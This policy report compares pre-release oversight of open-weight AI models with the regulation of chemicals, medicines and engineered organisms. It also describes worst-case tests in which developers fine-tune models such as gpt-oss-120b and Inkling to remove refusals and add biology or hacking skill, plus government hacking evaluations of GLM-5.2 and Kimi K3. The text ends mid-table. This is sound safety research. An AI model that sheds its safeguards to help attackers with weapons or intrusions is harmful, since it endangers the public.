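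Under the order, federal agencies develop secret benchmarks for measuring a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public may wait longer than that.

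The White House order says that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company that stays out of the scheme faces no penalty, although Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that it may find government contracts harder to win. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme has not stayed voluntary in practice.

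In this review, unlike the EU's, officials get the model and test it themselves, so they don't depend on the developer's account. But the order doesn't ask for a written case for release, and its benchmarks measure only hacking. A model that gave dangerous help with pathogens but was poor at breaking into computers could fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

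### The unpublished framework and its open-weight exemption

The order left most of the detail to a framework that officials finished in early August. They showed it to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. It was still unreleased on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Outsiders know about it only from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

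According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The review would include limits on employees' access to the model, storage in a high-security environment and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit near-final models instead of early versions, which makes the tests more relevant to what the public will get.

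The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Officials therefore have no scheduled review of an open-weight model before or after its release.

The exemption for open-weight models may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the industry on the day of the briefing that they were considering adding these models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese report based on American news coverage, describes the exemption as applying to US models and says an open-weight model might face review later if its abilities jumped.

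One argument for the exemption is that the government can't apply a voluntary scheme evenly. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who thought the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, open-weight models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. If American developers had to wait while Chinese ones published freely, users might download the Chinese models instead. This is a good reason not to delay an American model that adds nothing to what people can already download, but a much weaker reason not to delay the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability. Without a review, the government may not know which kind of model it is dealing with.

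### California, New York and Illinois

State laws apply to open-weight models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Huxiu notes that the total includes later retraining, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages. The law defines deployment as making a model available to others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing its weights.

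The developer must publish a transparency report before or at deployment. A smaller company's report is little more than a product description, covering the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A start-up could therefore publish the weights of a very capable model and comply without disclosing any risk assessment.

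SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information from a model if people can already find it in a similar form somewhere other than another foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model's answers add no risk. This stops each developer from excusing its model by pointing to the last one released.

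New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the only provision that could have made weak evidence a legal obstacle to release, and the amended act drops it. The act now follows California in requiring large developers to publish frameworks and reports. They must also file a statement about their ownership with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

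Illinois's law names development as well as deployment as a trigger, according to Huxiu, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin at deployment. Congress may override some of these state requirements. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would temporarily displace certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### China's security assessment and filing

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Legally, this is a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they open the service to the public, which makes this the closest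 of these schemes to an approval regime.

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out how providers should test. It lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and inaccurate answers in sensitive services. Providers build three banks of test questions and draw samples from them.

| What the provider tests | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest permitted sample | Pass mark |
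|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the content is acceptable | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test stops a provider from passing the second with a model that refuses nearly everything. The numbers also let readers compare services, which the EU's more open-ended report does not. But a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks that a provider can correct later, but it would be a poor standard for instructions on making a weapon, where a single accurate answer may be enough.

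Providers also have to check samples of their training data and reject sources with too much illegal or harmful content. For open-weight models, this may be the longest-lasting safeguard in the assessment, because users who remove a filter still can't easily add knowledge that the model never learned.

The filing duty applies to services offered to the public. On the face of the Measures, this covers a company that builds a public chatbot from a model's weights, but not one that only uploads the weights for others to download. Chinese developers often do both, so the hosted versions of many Chinese open-weight models have passed an assessment. The tests cover the model as the provider configured it, with its refusals and filters working, so a copy that someone abroad downloads and modifies to remove the refusals has not been assessed.

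### Proposals for a model registry

Under these schemes, no authority has a full record of which advanced models exist. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues proposed a registry that would create such a record for a single country.

Parts of such a registry already exist. The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection. China's regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the filing. New York will collect ownership information on its large developers. These lists record different things, so a single open-weight model could appear as a model in the EU, as a service in China and only under its developer's name in New York.

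A registry would be most useful for open-weight models if it recorded something that identified the weights themselves. Developers could file a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weight files, and hosting sites could use it to detect exact copies. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so quantised and fine-tuned versions wouldn't match. Detecting those would require the more robust fingerprints that Tse and colleagues describe, but these don't yet survive every alteration. A registry could still record who released a model, when, and with what evidence, which would help investigators after an incident.

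The main objections to a registry are that it would add to the overlapping documents developers already file or publish in several places, and that a national registry cannot compel a foreign developer whose weights can be downloaded. McKernon and colleagues' rule that businesses may use only registered models would put pressure on foreign companies that want customers, but it would not stop a criminal from using a private copy.

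### Questions about copies and derivatives

The EU's Code comes closest to covering persistence and spread. Its list of features that make a risk systemic includes harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse" and harm that grows with a model's reach. Developers must consider their release strategy, the number of users and how easily an attacker could remove the safeguards. Those safeguards must withstand hostile fine-tuning to a degree that suits the method of release, and the Code suggests withholding the weights at first as one way to reduce risk.

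A developer could satisfy all of this with a paragraph on its release strategy. The Code does not require developers to estimate how many copies would remain after a withdrawal, how many derivatives people would make, or how the risk would change if people kept improving the model for years, and neither do SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Chinese standard. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but it has no equivalent requirement for weights they intend to release.

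Modified models mostly fall outside these rules too. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of this, so a person who does it and publishes the result does not have to report to the AI Office.

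The Code's duties also end at points that suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. A developer must protect a model's weights from theft until it publishes or deletes them, which makes sense because anyone can download published weights. But post-market monitoring, as the Code defines it, lasts only until the developer stops offering the model. A company that took down an open-weight model because it proved dangerous could stop monitoring it that day, while other people kept running their copies.

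## How are chemicals, medicines and engineered organisms checked before release?

Governments already regulate products that their makers cannot fully take back. A chemical can stay in soil and water for decades, a medicine can injure many patients before anyone notices a pattern, and a genetically modified plant can pass its new genes to wild relatives. EU law requires chemical companies to register safety data before selling their products. US law requires approval for new medicines, and EU law requires approval for engineered organisms. Companies may release these organisms only in steps and sell them only for a limited period.

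Writers on AI policy have drawn mostly on the regulation of medicines. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the model people mention most often when calling for stricter AI rules. The parallels with persistent chemicals and engineered organisms are inferences from two EU laws that were not written with AI in mind.

### Registering a chemical

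The EU regulates industrial chemicals mainly through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). Under its central rule, "no data, no market", a company must register a substance before making or importing one tonne or more of it a year. The regulation is based on the principle that companies themselves must ensure that their substances do no harm.

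The company sends a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The dossier identifies the substance, describes its manufacture and uses, classifies its hazards, explains how to handle it safely and summarises the required studies. To keep certain items off the internet, the company must explain how publishing them could harm someone's commercial interests.

ECHA then has three weeks to check that the dossier is complete. If it raises no objection in that time, the company may start production. If something is missing, ECHA sets a deadline and rejects the registration if the company doesn't meet it. The completeness check does not cover the quality of the data, so a company could submit a poor study of the right kind and be on the market within a month. ECHA may assess data quality later, in a separate compliance check.

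The data that a company must provide depend on how much of the substance it makes or imports.

| Tonnes per company per year | What the company must add to its dossier | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Basic data on physical properties and hazards | Damage to genes in bacteria; how readily microbes break the substance down |
| 10 or more | More toxicity data and a chemical safety report | A 28-day study in rodents |
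| 100 or more | Proposals for longer tests | A 90-day study; build-up in fish |
| 1,000 or more | Proposals for the most demanding tests | Effects on reproduction; cancer |

In the two highest tonnage bands, a company can submit proposals for the additional tests instead of results, partly so that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) can prevent unnecessary animal testing. The company can therefore sell thousands of tonnes of a substance before doing the most informative studies.

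Tonnage works as a trigger because a manufacturer knows how much it makes and must tell ECHA as soon as it reaches the next threshold. The developer of a hosted model could similarly count users, but a developer that publishes weights cannot, because downloads are a poor guide to use and are known only after release. The computing thresholds in AI laws avoid this problem, but they measure how much computation was used to train a model rather than how many people it will affect.

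The bands also apply to each company separately, so ten companies that each make nine tonnes of a substance put 90 tonnes on the market without any of them having to write a safety report. AI rules have a similar gap if many people each make a small change to the same model.

REACH's research exemption allows a company, for five years, to supply an unregistered substance to named customers for product development. ECHA can require that only those customers' staff handle the substance, that it never reaches the public and that the company collects any that is left over. An AI developer can give vetted testers early access on similar terms, but it can be sure of ending that access only if it keeps the weights on computers it controls.

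### What the compliance checks found

*REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015), a study from the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), screened dossiers for substances in the highest tonnage band. It checked eight kinds of information, including effects on reproduction and breakdown in the environment. Of the 1,814 dossiers it could evaluate, 58% fell short of the legal requirements on at least one kind. Another 42% contained at least one item that the screening could not settle, and only one dossier passed on all eight.

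The dossiers were more complete than these figures suggest. Most of those that failed had problems with only one or two of the eight items, but a single failed item was enough to fail the whole dossier. If each item had an independent 10% chance of failing, 57% of dossiers would fail.

Later results are broken down by item. In 2018, BfR reported that in the highest tonnage band an average of 31% of the data for each item complied and 32% did not. For substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) found that 45% complied and 24% did not. The rest needed more analysis than the projects could do.

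ECHA's own checks have higher failure rates because it tends to pick dossiers that look incomplete. Its director of evaluation reported in BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations* that 69% of more than 1,000 dossiers checked by the end of 2013 were non-compliant. In 2025, 214 checks led to 208 requests for more data, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). ECHA considered 70% of the replies it received that year sufficient. The share of dossiers it must check by law rose from 5% to 20% in 2019, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

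A non-compliant dossier means that the company sold the chemical, which may or may not be dangerous, without all the evidence the law requires, sometimes for years. A registry of AI models that checked only whether files were complete would probably have the same weakness.

Two of the common faults have close counterparts in AI. Springer and colleagues often found that the material a company had tested did not match the substance it had registered. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it tests a hosted model with all its filters running and then publishes the weights without them. Companies also relied heavily on "read-across", which means using data from a similar chemical instead of testing their own. BfR found that companies departed from the standard tests for about 70% of the items, often without adequate justification. The EU's shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" AI models depends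 on the same kind of inference.

REACH is stricter when a company wants to reuse another company's studies of the same substance. The company must get the other's permission and show that the two products match, including in their purity and the nature of their impurities. The maker of a fine-tuned model would struggle to show a similar match with the original model, because a small change to the weights can remove a model's refusals.

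The comparison with AI models is weakest on testing. A molecule's properties stay the same across laboratories and over time, whereas users can alter a model. Companies test chemicals with internationally recognised methods that other laboratories can repeat, but evaluators have no comparable set of standard tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. A chemical company can also list the uses it expects and estimate exposure for each one. The developer of a general-purpose model can do this only in part.

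### Persistence as a reason for control

At ten tonnes a year or more, a company must also assess whether its substance breaks down slowly and builds up in living things. The EU (2011) set numerical criteria for substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) and for those that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). The criteria use a substance's half-life, the time it takes for half of it to break down, and its bioconcentration factor, which compares its concentration in fish or other aquatic life with that in the surrounding water.

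| Property | PBT | vPvB |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in seawater | Over 60 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine water | Over 40 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | Over 180 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine sediment | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Bioconcentration factor | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 |
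| Toxicity | Required, for example long-term harm to aquatic life at very low concentrations, or cancer | Not required |

A substance counts as persistent if it exceeds any one of the half-lives. If the EU puts a PBT or vPvB substance on REACH's authorisation list, companies need permission to keep using it. REACH therefore requires only registration for most chemicals but approval for a few, and it can require approval before anyone has shown that a substance is toxic.

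The assessment also covers what a substance turns into. A chemical that breaks down within days can still qualify if one of its breakdown products lasts for years. An AI developer could likewise assess the derivatives people are likely to make as well as the model it publishes.

In *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019) argue that regulators should act on high persistence even if a substance doesn't accumulate in living things and has no known toxic effect. If companies keep releasing a highly persistent chemical, its concentration in the environment keeps rising, which makes harm more likely, including kinds of harm that nobody has thought to test for. By the time scientists discover the harm, the contamination may take decades or centuries to reverse.

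A chemical with a longer half-life builds up more in the environment and takes longer to disappear after releases stop. If a factory releases one tonne of a chemical every year, the amount in the environment eventually levels off at the annual release multiplied by the half-life in years and divided by 0.69. That is about 0.24 tonnes for a half-life of 60 days and about 29 tonnes for a half-life of 20 years. If the factory then closes, the short-lived chemical falls to 1% of its peak in about 13 months, while the long-lived one takes about 133 years.

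Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, caused harm that nobody had tested for. They were popular because they were stable and barely toxic, but their stability also let them drift up to the stratosphere, where they damaged the ozone layer.

Critics can object that persistence is not itself a harm. Durability is often the reason for making a product, and a less durable substitute may need replacing more often or be more toxic. Half-lives also vary with temperature, light and the microbes present, so a laboratory result may not hold in a cold sea. A strict rule against persistent substances would restrict many that never hurt anyone. Cousins and colleagues' argument is strongest for substances that people release continuously and in large amounts, and could replace with something else.

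EU law has not adopted the argument in general. REACH exempts polymers, the main ingredient of plastics, from registration, although many last a very long time. But persistence was central to the case that five European countries made in 2023 for restricting PFAS, a large family of long-lived industrial chemicals. No major changes to REACH are expected soon, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026).

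Cousins and colleagues' argument about chemicals applies only partly to AI. Published weights don't decay, and people may discover harmful uses for them long after release, so the point about late discovery carries over well. The point about rising concentrations fits less well, because a persistent chemical goes on exposing people and wildlife, while an unused copy of the weights does nothing.

Copies of almost any open-weight model can last indefinitely, so a rule based on persistence alone would restrict all such models or none, regardless of how dangerous each one is. Persistence is more useful as a reason to ask for stronger evidence about a model's abilities before release.

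Chemists have also addressed how small risks add up. The Brussels Times describes a proposal for a "risk cup", which recognizes that each chemical may be within its own safety limit while their combined risk exceeds what people or ecosystems can bear. The same reasoning applies to AI releases that each add a little risk.

### Trials and approval for medicines

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States first tests it in laboratories and on animals, then, with the FDA's permission, in people. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, summarise the usual sequence of human trials. Phase I tests for basic toxicity in people without the disease, usually a few dozen. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients, typically hundreds at first and then thousands. The company submits all the results in a very large dossier, and the FDA decides whether to let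 it market the drug. After approval, the FDA can demand more studies, collect reports of side effects, change the label or remove the drug from sale.

The FDA has a much better view of the evidence than ECHA does. It follows trials on roughly the same schedule as the company running them, so a failed trial is hard to hide. Companies also have a continuing reason to behave well, because they will need FDA approval for their next drug.

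The US system took decades to reach this form. A 1906 law let the government act only after a drug was on sale. Congress introduced review before sale in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. A company could still start selling a drug if the FDA did not object in time, much as under REACH today. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in other countries, Congress required companies to prove that a drug works and to wait for approval before selling it.

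Drug trials often measure a stand-in for what patients care about. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink, because waiting to see who lives longer would take years. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine, regulators now approve most or all new drugs on such evidence. AI evaluators do something similar when they use a benchmark score to estimate how much a model would help a real attacker. Medical researchers can eventually check the stand-in against deaths and illness, but AI evaluators have few real attacks to check theirs against.

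### What approval misses

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, measured how often safety problems appear after approval. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved in those years for a median of 11.7 years, ending in February 2017. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new or stronger "boxed warnings" (the most serious warnings on US drug labels), and public safety announcements by the FDA.

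There were 123 such events: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 announcements. They affected 71 of the 222 products, or 32%. For half of the affected products, the first event came more than 4.2 years after approval. Events were more common among biological medicines, psychiatric drugs, and drugs approved through the FDA's accelerated pathway or close to a review deadline.

The study shows that an experienced regulator with trial results from patients still learned important things about many products years after approving them. It doesn't show that the FDA should have rejected a third of these products. The FDA withdrew only 1.4% of them, and evidently judged that a warning was enough for most of the others. The study also doesn't show that faster review caused the problems, because the accelerated pathway is for serious diseases, and those drugs may differ in other ways.

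Drug companies don't always finish the research that is supposed to fill gaps in the evidence after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power to act drops sharply once a drug is on the market.

Discovering a harm after release is less damaging for medicines than it would be for published model weights. People can keep taking a drug only while a company keeps making it, and doctors and pharmacists can pass on new warnings. The developer of an open-weight model can't end its use by stopping supply, and has no similar intermediaries to warn users.

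The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, compares general-purpose AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It finds the models at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous, and recommends requiring regulatory approval before they reach the market. It acknowledges that the FDA mostly evaluates products in narrow contexts and might miss a general-purpose model's unexpected abilities.

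The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach fits finished applications better than the models they are built on. A regulator can ask whether a tool for reading X-rays is safe and effective, but it may be impossible to list in advance every harm a general-purpose model could do. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the conditions for effective approval of AI models may not yet exist.

The disagreement is partly about where a regulator can still intervene. Approving applications is reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer can cut off a dangerous application. But it does little to stop someone who has downloaded a model's weights from building a harmful tool without approval.

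The AI Now Institute also sees FDA regulation as a way to produce knowledge. Drug companies learned much more about how their products work once they needed evidence to sell them. The FDA makes them show benefits as well as risks, whereas AI developers often assert the benefits of a release without measuring them. A much milder law than one requiring approval could ask AI developers to show both benefits and risks.

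### Releasing engineered organisms in steps

Unlike with medicines, new copies of engineered organisms and published model weights can appear without the maker's help. The EU's Directive 2001/18/EC (2001) covers the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms, such as crops with an added gene that protects them from insects. Its preamble states that living organisms may reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects may be irreversible. A company needs written consent even for a small field trial.

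The application must include an environmental risk assessment, which the company carries out in steps:

1. It identifies how the organism could cause harm, compared with the unmodified organism it came from.
2. It estimates how serious each harm would be, assuming that it happens.
3. It estimates how likely each harm is in the places where it will release the organism.
4. It combines seriousness and likelihood into an estimate of each risk.
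5. It chooses measures to manage the risks.
6. It judges the overall risk with those measures in place.

The company may not leave out a harm just because it seems unlikely. An AI developer that followed this rule would have to describe the harm people could do with its model, even if it expected the model's refusals to prevent most misuse.

Comparing a modified organism with an unmodified one resembles a marginal-risk assessment, except that the baseline is fixed. A company compares a new modified maize with ordinary maize, no matter how many modified varieties are already on sale. For AI models, the baseline usually rises with each release. A fixed baseline would show how much risk a series of small increases had added.

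Companies are expected to reduce containment gradually, for example by moving from a greenhouse to a small plot and then to larger fields, but only if the results of each step support the next. To sell the organism, a company applies separately to a national authority, which normally has 90 days to assess the application. Other EU countries can then comment or object. If none objects, the authority's consent is valid throughout the EU for up to ten years. The company must submit its monitoring results when it applies for renewal.

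AI developers also widen access in steps, but they have no equivalent of a small field trial between hosted access and published weights. A seed company can limit its trial's spread by planting it far from related crops or removing the flowers before they shed pollen. Some field trials may still be hard to reverse, so the directive requires consent for them too.

A time limit on consent, perhaps much shorter than the directive's ten years, would suit hosted models because developers would have to justify keeping a model in service as new evidence appeared. For an open-weight model, expiry could end only public distribution. The directive has the same limitation, because expiry stops lawful sales but does not remove plants that have already spread.

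The monitoring plan is easier to apply to AI models. One part tests assumptions in the risk assessment, such as that insects will not become resistant to the crop. The other is general surveillance for effects that nobody predicted. The consent states how long monitoring must last and can place duties on sellers and users, such as reporting where they grow the crop. An AI regulator could likewise set a monitoring period that continues after the developer withdraws a model, and ask hosting sites to report the derivatives they carry.

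## What should be tested before a model's weights are published?

Before publishing a model's weights, developers have usually tested the model by sending it dangerous requests and counting how often it refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that an attacker can first alter the model by removing its refusals, teaching it new skills or connecting it to other software. Developers therefore also have to test the models that others could make from the weights.

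### The models that others could make

A model can score very differently once it has been modified to stop refusing and trained further. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of two open-weight models. Before publishing it, OpenAI tested it on free-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then made a version that no longer refused and had extra training in biology, and this version outscored the experts. The first result alone would have suggested that the model had no dangerous knowledge.

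Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider a range of possible variants instead of a single system. They cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards exposes more dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones, so a developer should estimate this difference before deciding how large a model to train. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar hosted models.

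Testers can't try every way a model might be altered after release, so they have to decide which attackers to imitate. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers often leave this choice unstated. Zhang proposes that they describe the attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a reassuring result applies only to attackers with a student's resources or also to governments.

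Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker: ordinary users who rely on other people's tools, skilled developers with modest computing power, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Testing only what an ordinary user could do would miss most of the danger, because ordinary users can download versions that professionals have altered. A group that could build an equally good model itself gains little from the release. Testers therefore learn the most by imitating someone who can alter the model but couldn't have built it.

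### Why the limits are lower for open weights

Suppose a hosted model could help with a certain crime, but its filters and account checks stop 19 in 20 attempts. If the developer publishes the weights and criminals make the same number of attempts without those protections, 20 times as many succeed, even though the model is no more capable. The limit on dangerous ability should therefore be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

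Tse and colleagues build their framework around this reasoning. They assess a release on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the developer considers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and how people use the model, and who oversees them | Anyone can run it in any setting, often unobserved |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including accidents | Every kind of attacker gains access at once |
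| Enabling capability | Which abilities make a particular harm possible | The developer must assess the most that outsiders could get from the weights |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from the harm | Defenders can also use and adapt the model |

A release is too risky when the first three dimensions together create more danger than society can absorb. A model that is too risky to release one year could therefore become acceptable the next, once hospitals and power companies have repaired their software. The assessment places each model in one of three zones.

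| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and hosting sites | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a limit set for its field, such as biological threats or hacking | Suspend or postpone release |

The green zone is the strictest part of the scheme because a developer must show that the risk stays acceptable even after someone has removed the model's refusals of dangerous requests. In the yellow zone, many of the usual measures, such as checking customers' identities, work only while the developer controls access, as Z.AI did at first with GLM-5.3. If a model is found after release to belong in the red zone, only society's other defences remain.

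The framework has no formula for combining the four dimensions, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is especially hard to judge, because people in both well-defended and poorly defended countries can download the model. A developer that assesses only its home country will underestimate the danger elsewhere. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in where the boundaries between zones are set. The framework leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI systems, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it.

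### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

A worst-case modification test measures what a model can do after a capable outsider has altered it and removed its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b, using OpenAI's own training methods. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but couldn't train an equally good model from scratch.

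The researchers altered the model so that it refused almost no harmful requests but kept its general abilities, and they gave some versions further training in biology or hacking. They compared the results with three open-weight models that were already available, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to simulate access by an attacker who had got round its safeguards.

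| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about creating a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Solving problems with unpublished protocols | Worse | Better by more than chance would explain |

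The altered model still fell short of human experts at finding faults in protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, took part in four further tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 in these tests, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code in private might accept that many failures, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

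OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reduces the release decision to two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices real help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group answered no to the first. On the second, the company found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of the tests.

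The team altered its own model, gpt-oss, but not the rival models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it probably was, which strengthens the case for releasing it. But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the rival models would be if someone altered them, which the next developer needs to know. The test may also have understated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and they didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

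### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, carried out a similar but narrower test before releasing Inkling on 15 July (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company modified Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests, then tested the modified versions on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company found that they gave attackers no new help and performed comparably to existing open-weight models.

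Four outside organisations also examined Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, and FAR.AI tested its knowledge of weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage by the model itself. None found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models. The outside scrutiny was wider than Wallace and colleagues describe for gpt-oss, but *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives no scores, so readers can't judge how close the results were. The company describes training variants of the model to comply, but doesn't mention training them to become better at anything dangerous.

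Government institutes have published more figures, though for unaltered models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, three weeks after Z.AI released the weights. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Z.AI had not reported any results of its own for hacking, resistance to hijacking or the strength of the model's safeguards.

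CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with the model's own safeguards removed, and it describes its findings about misuse as a lower bound. This omission probably matters little for writing software attacks, because the model refused none of the ten tasks CAISI used to test its refusals. It could matter more in biology, where the model refused some sensitive questions, though fewer than the American models did.

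CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, before its weights were due to become public. Moonshot opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the results on 23 July. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% for progress towards working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained the most serious kind of control over the target, while the best models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

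In another test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly protected networks once someone has given it a way in.

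AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares when open-weight and hosted models reached similar levels of hacking ability. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched leading hosted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full abilities, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

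| Model | Testers | Version tested | Were the weights already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, with SecureBio | Refusals removed, with extra training in biology or hacking | No |
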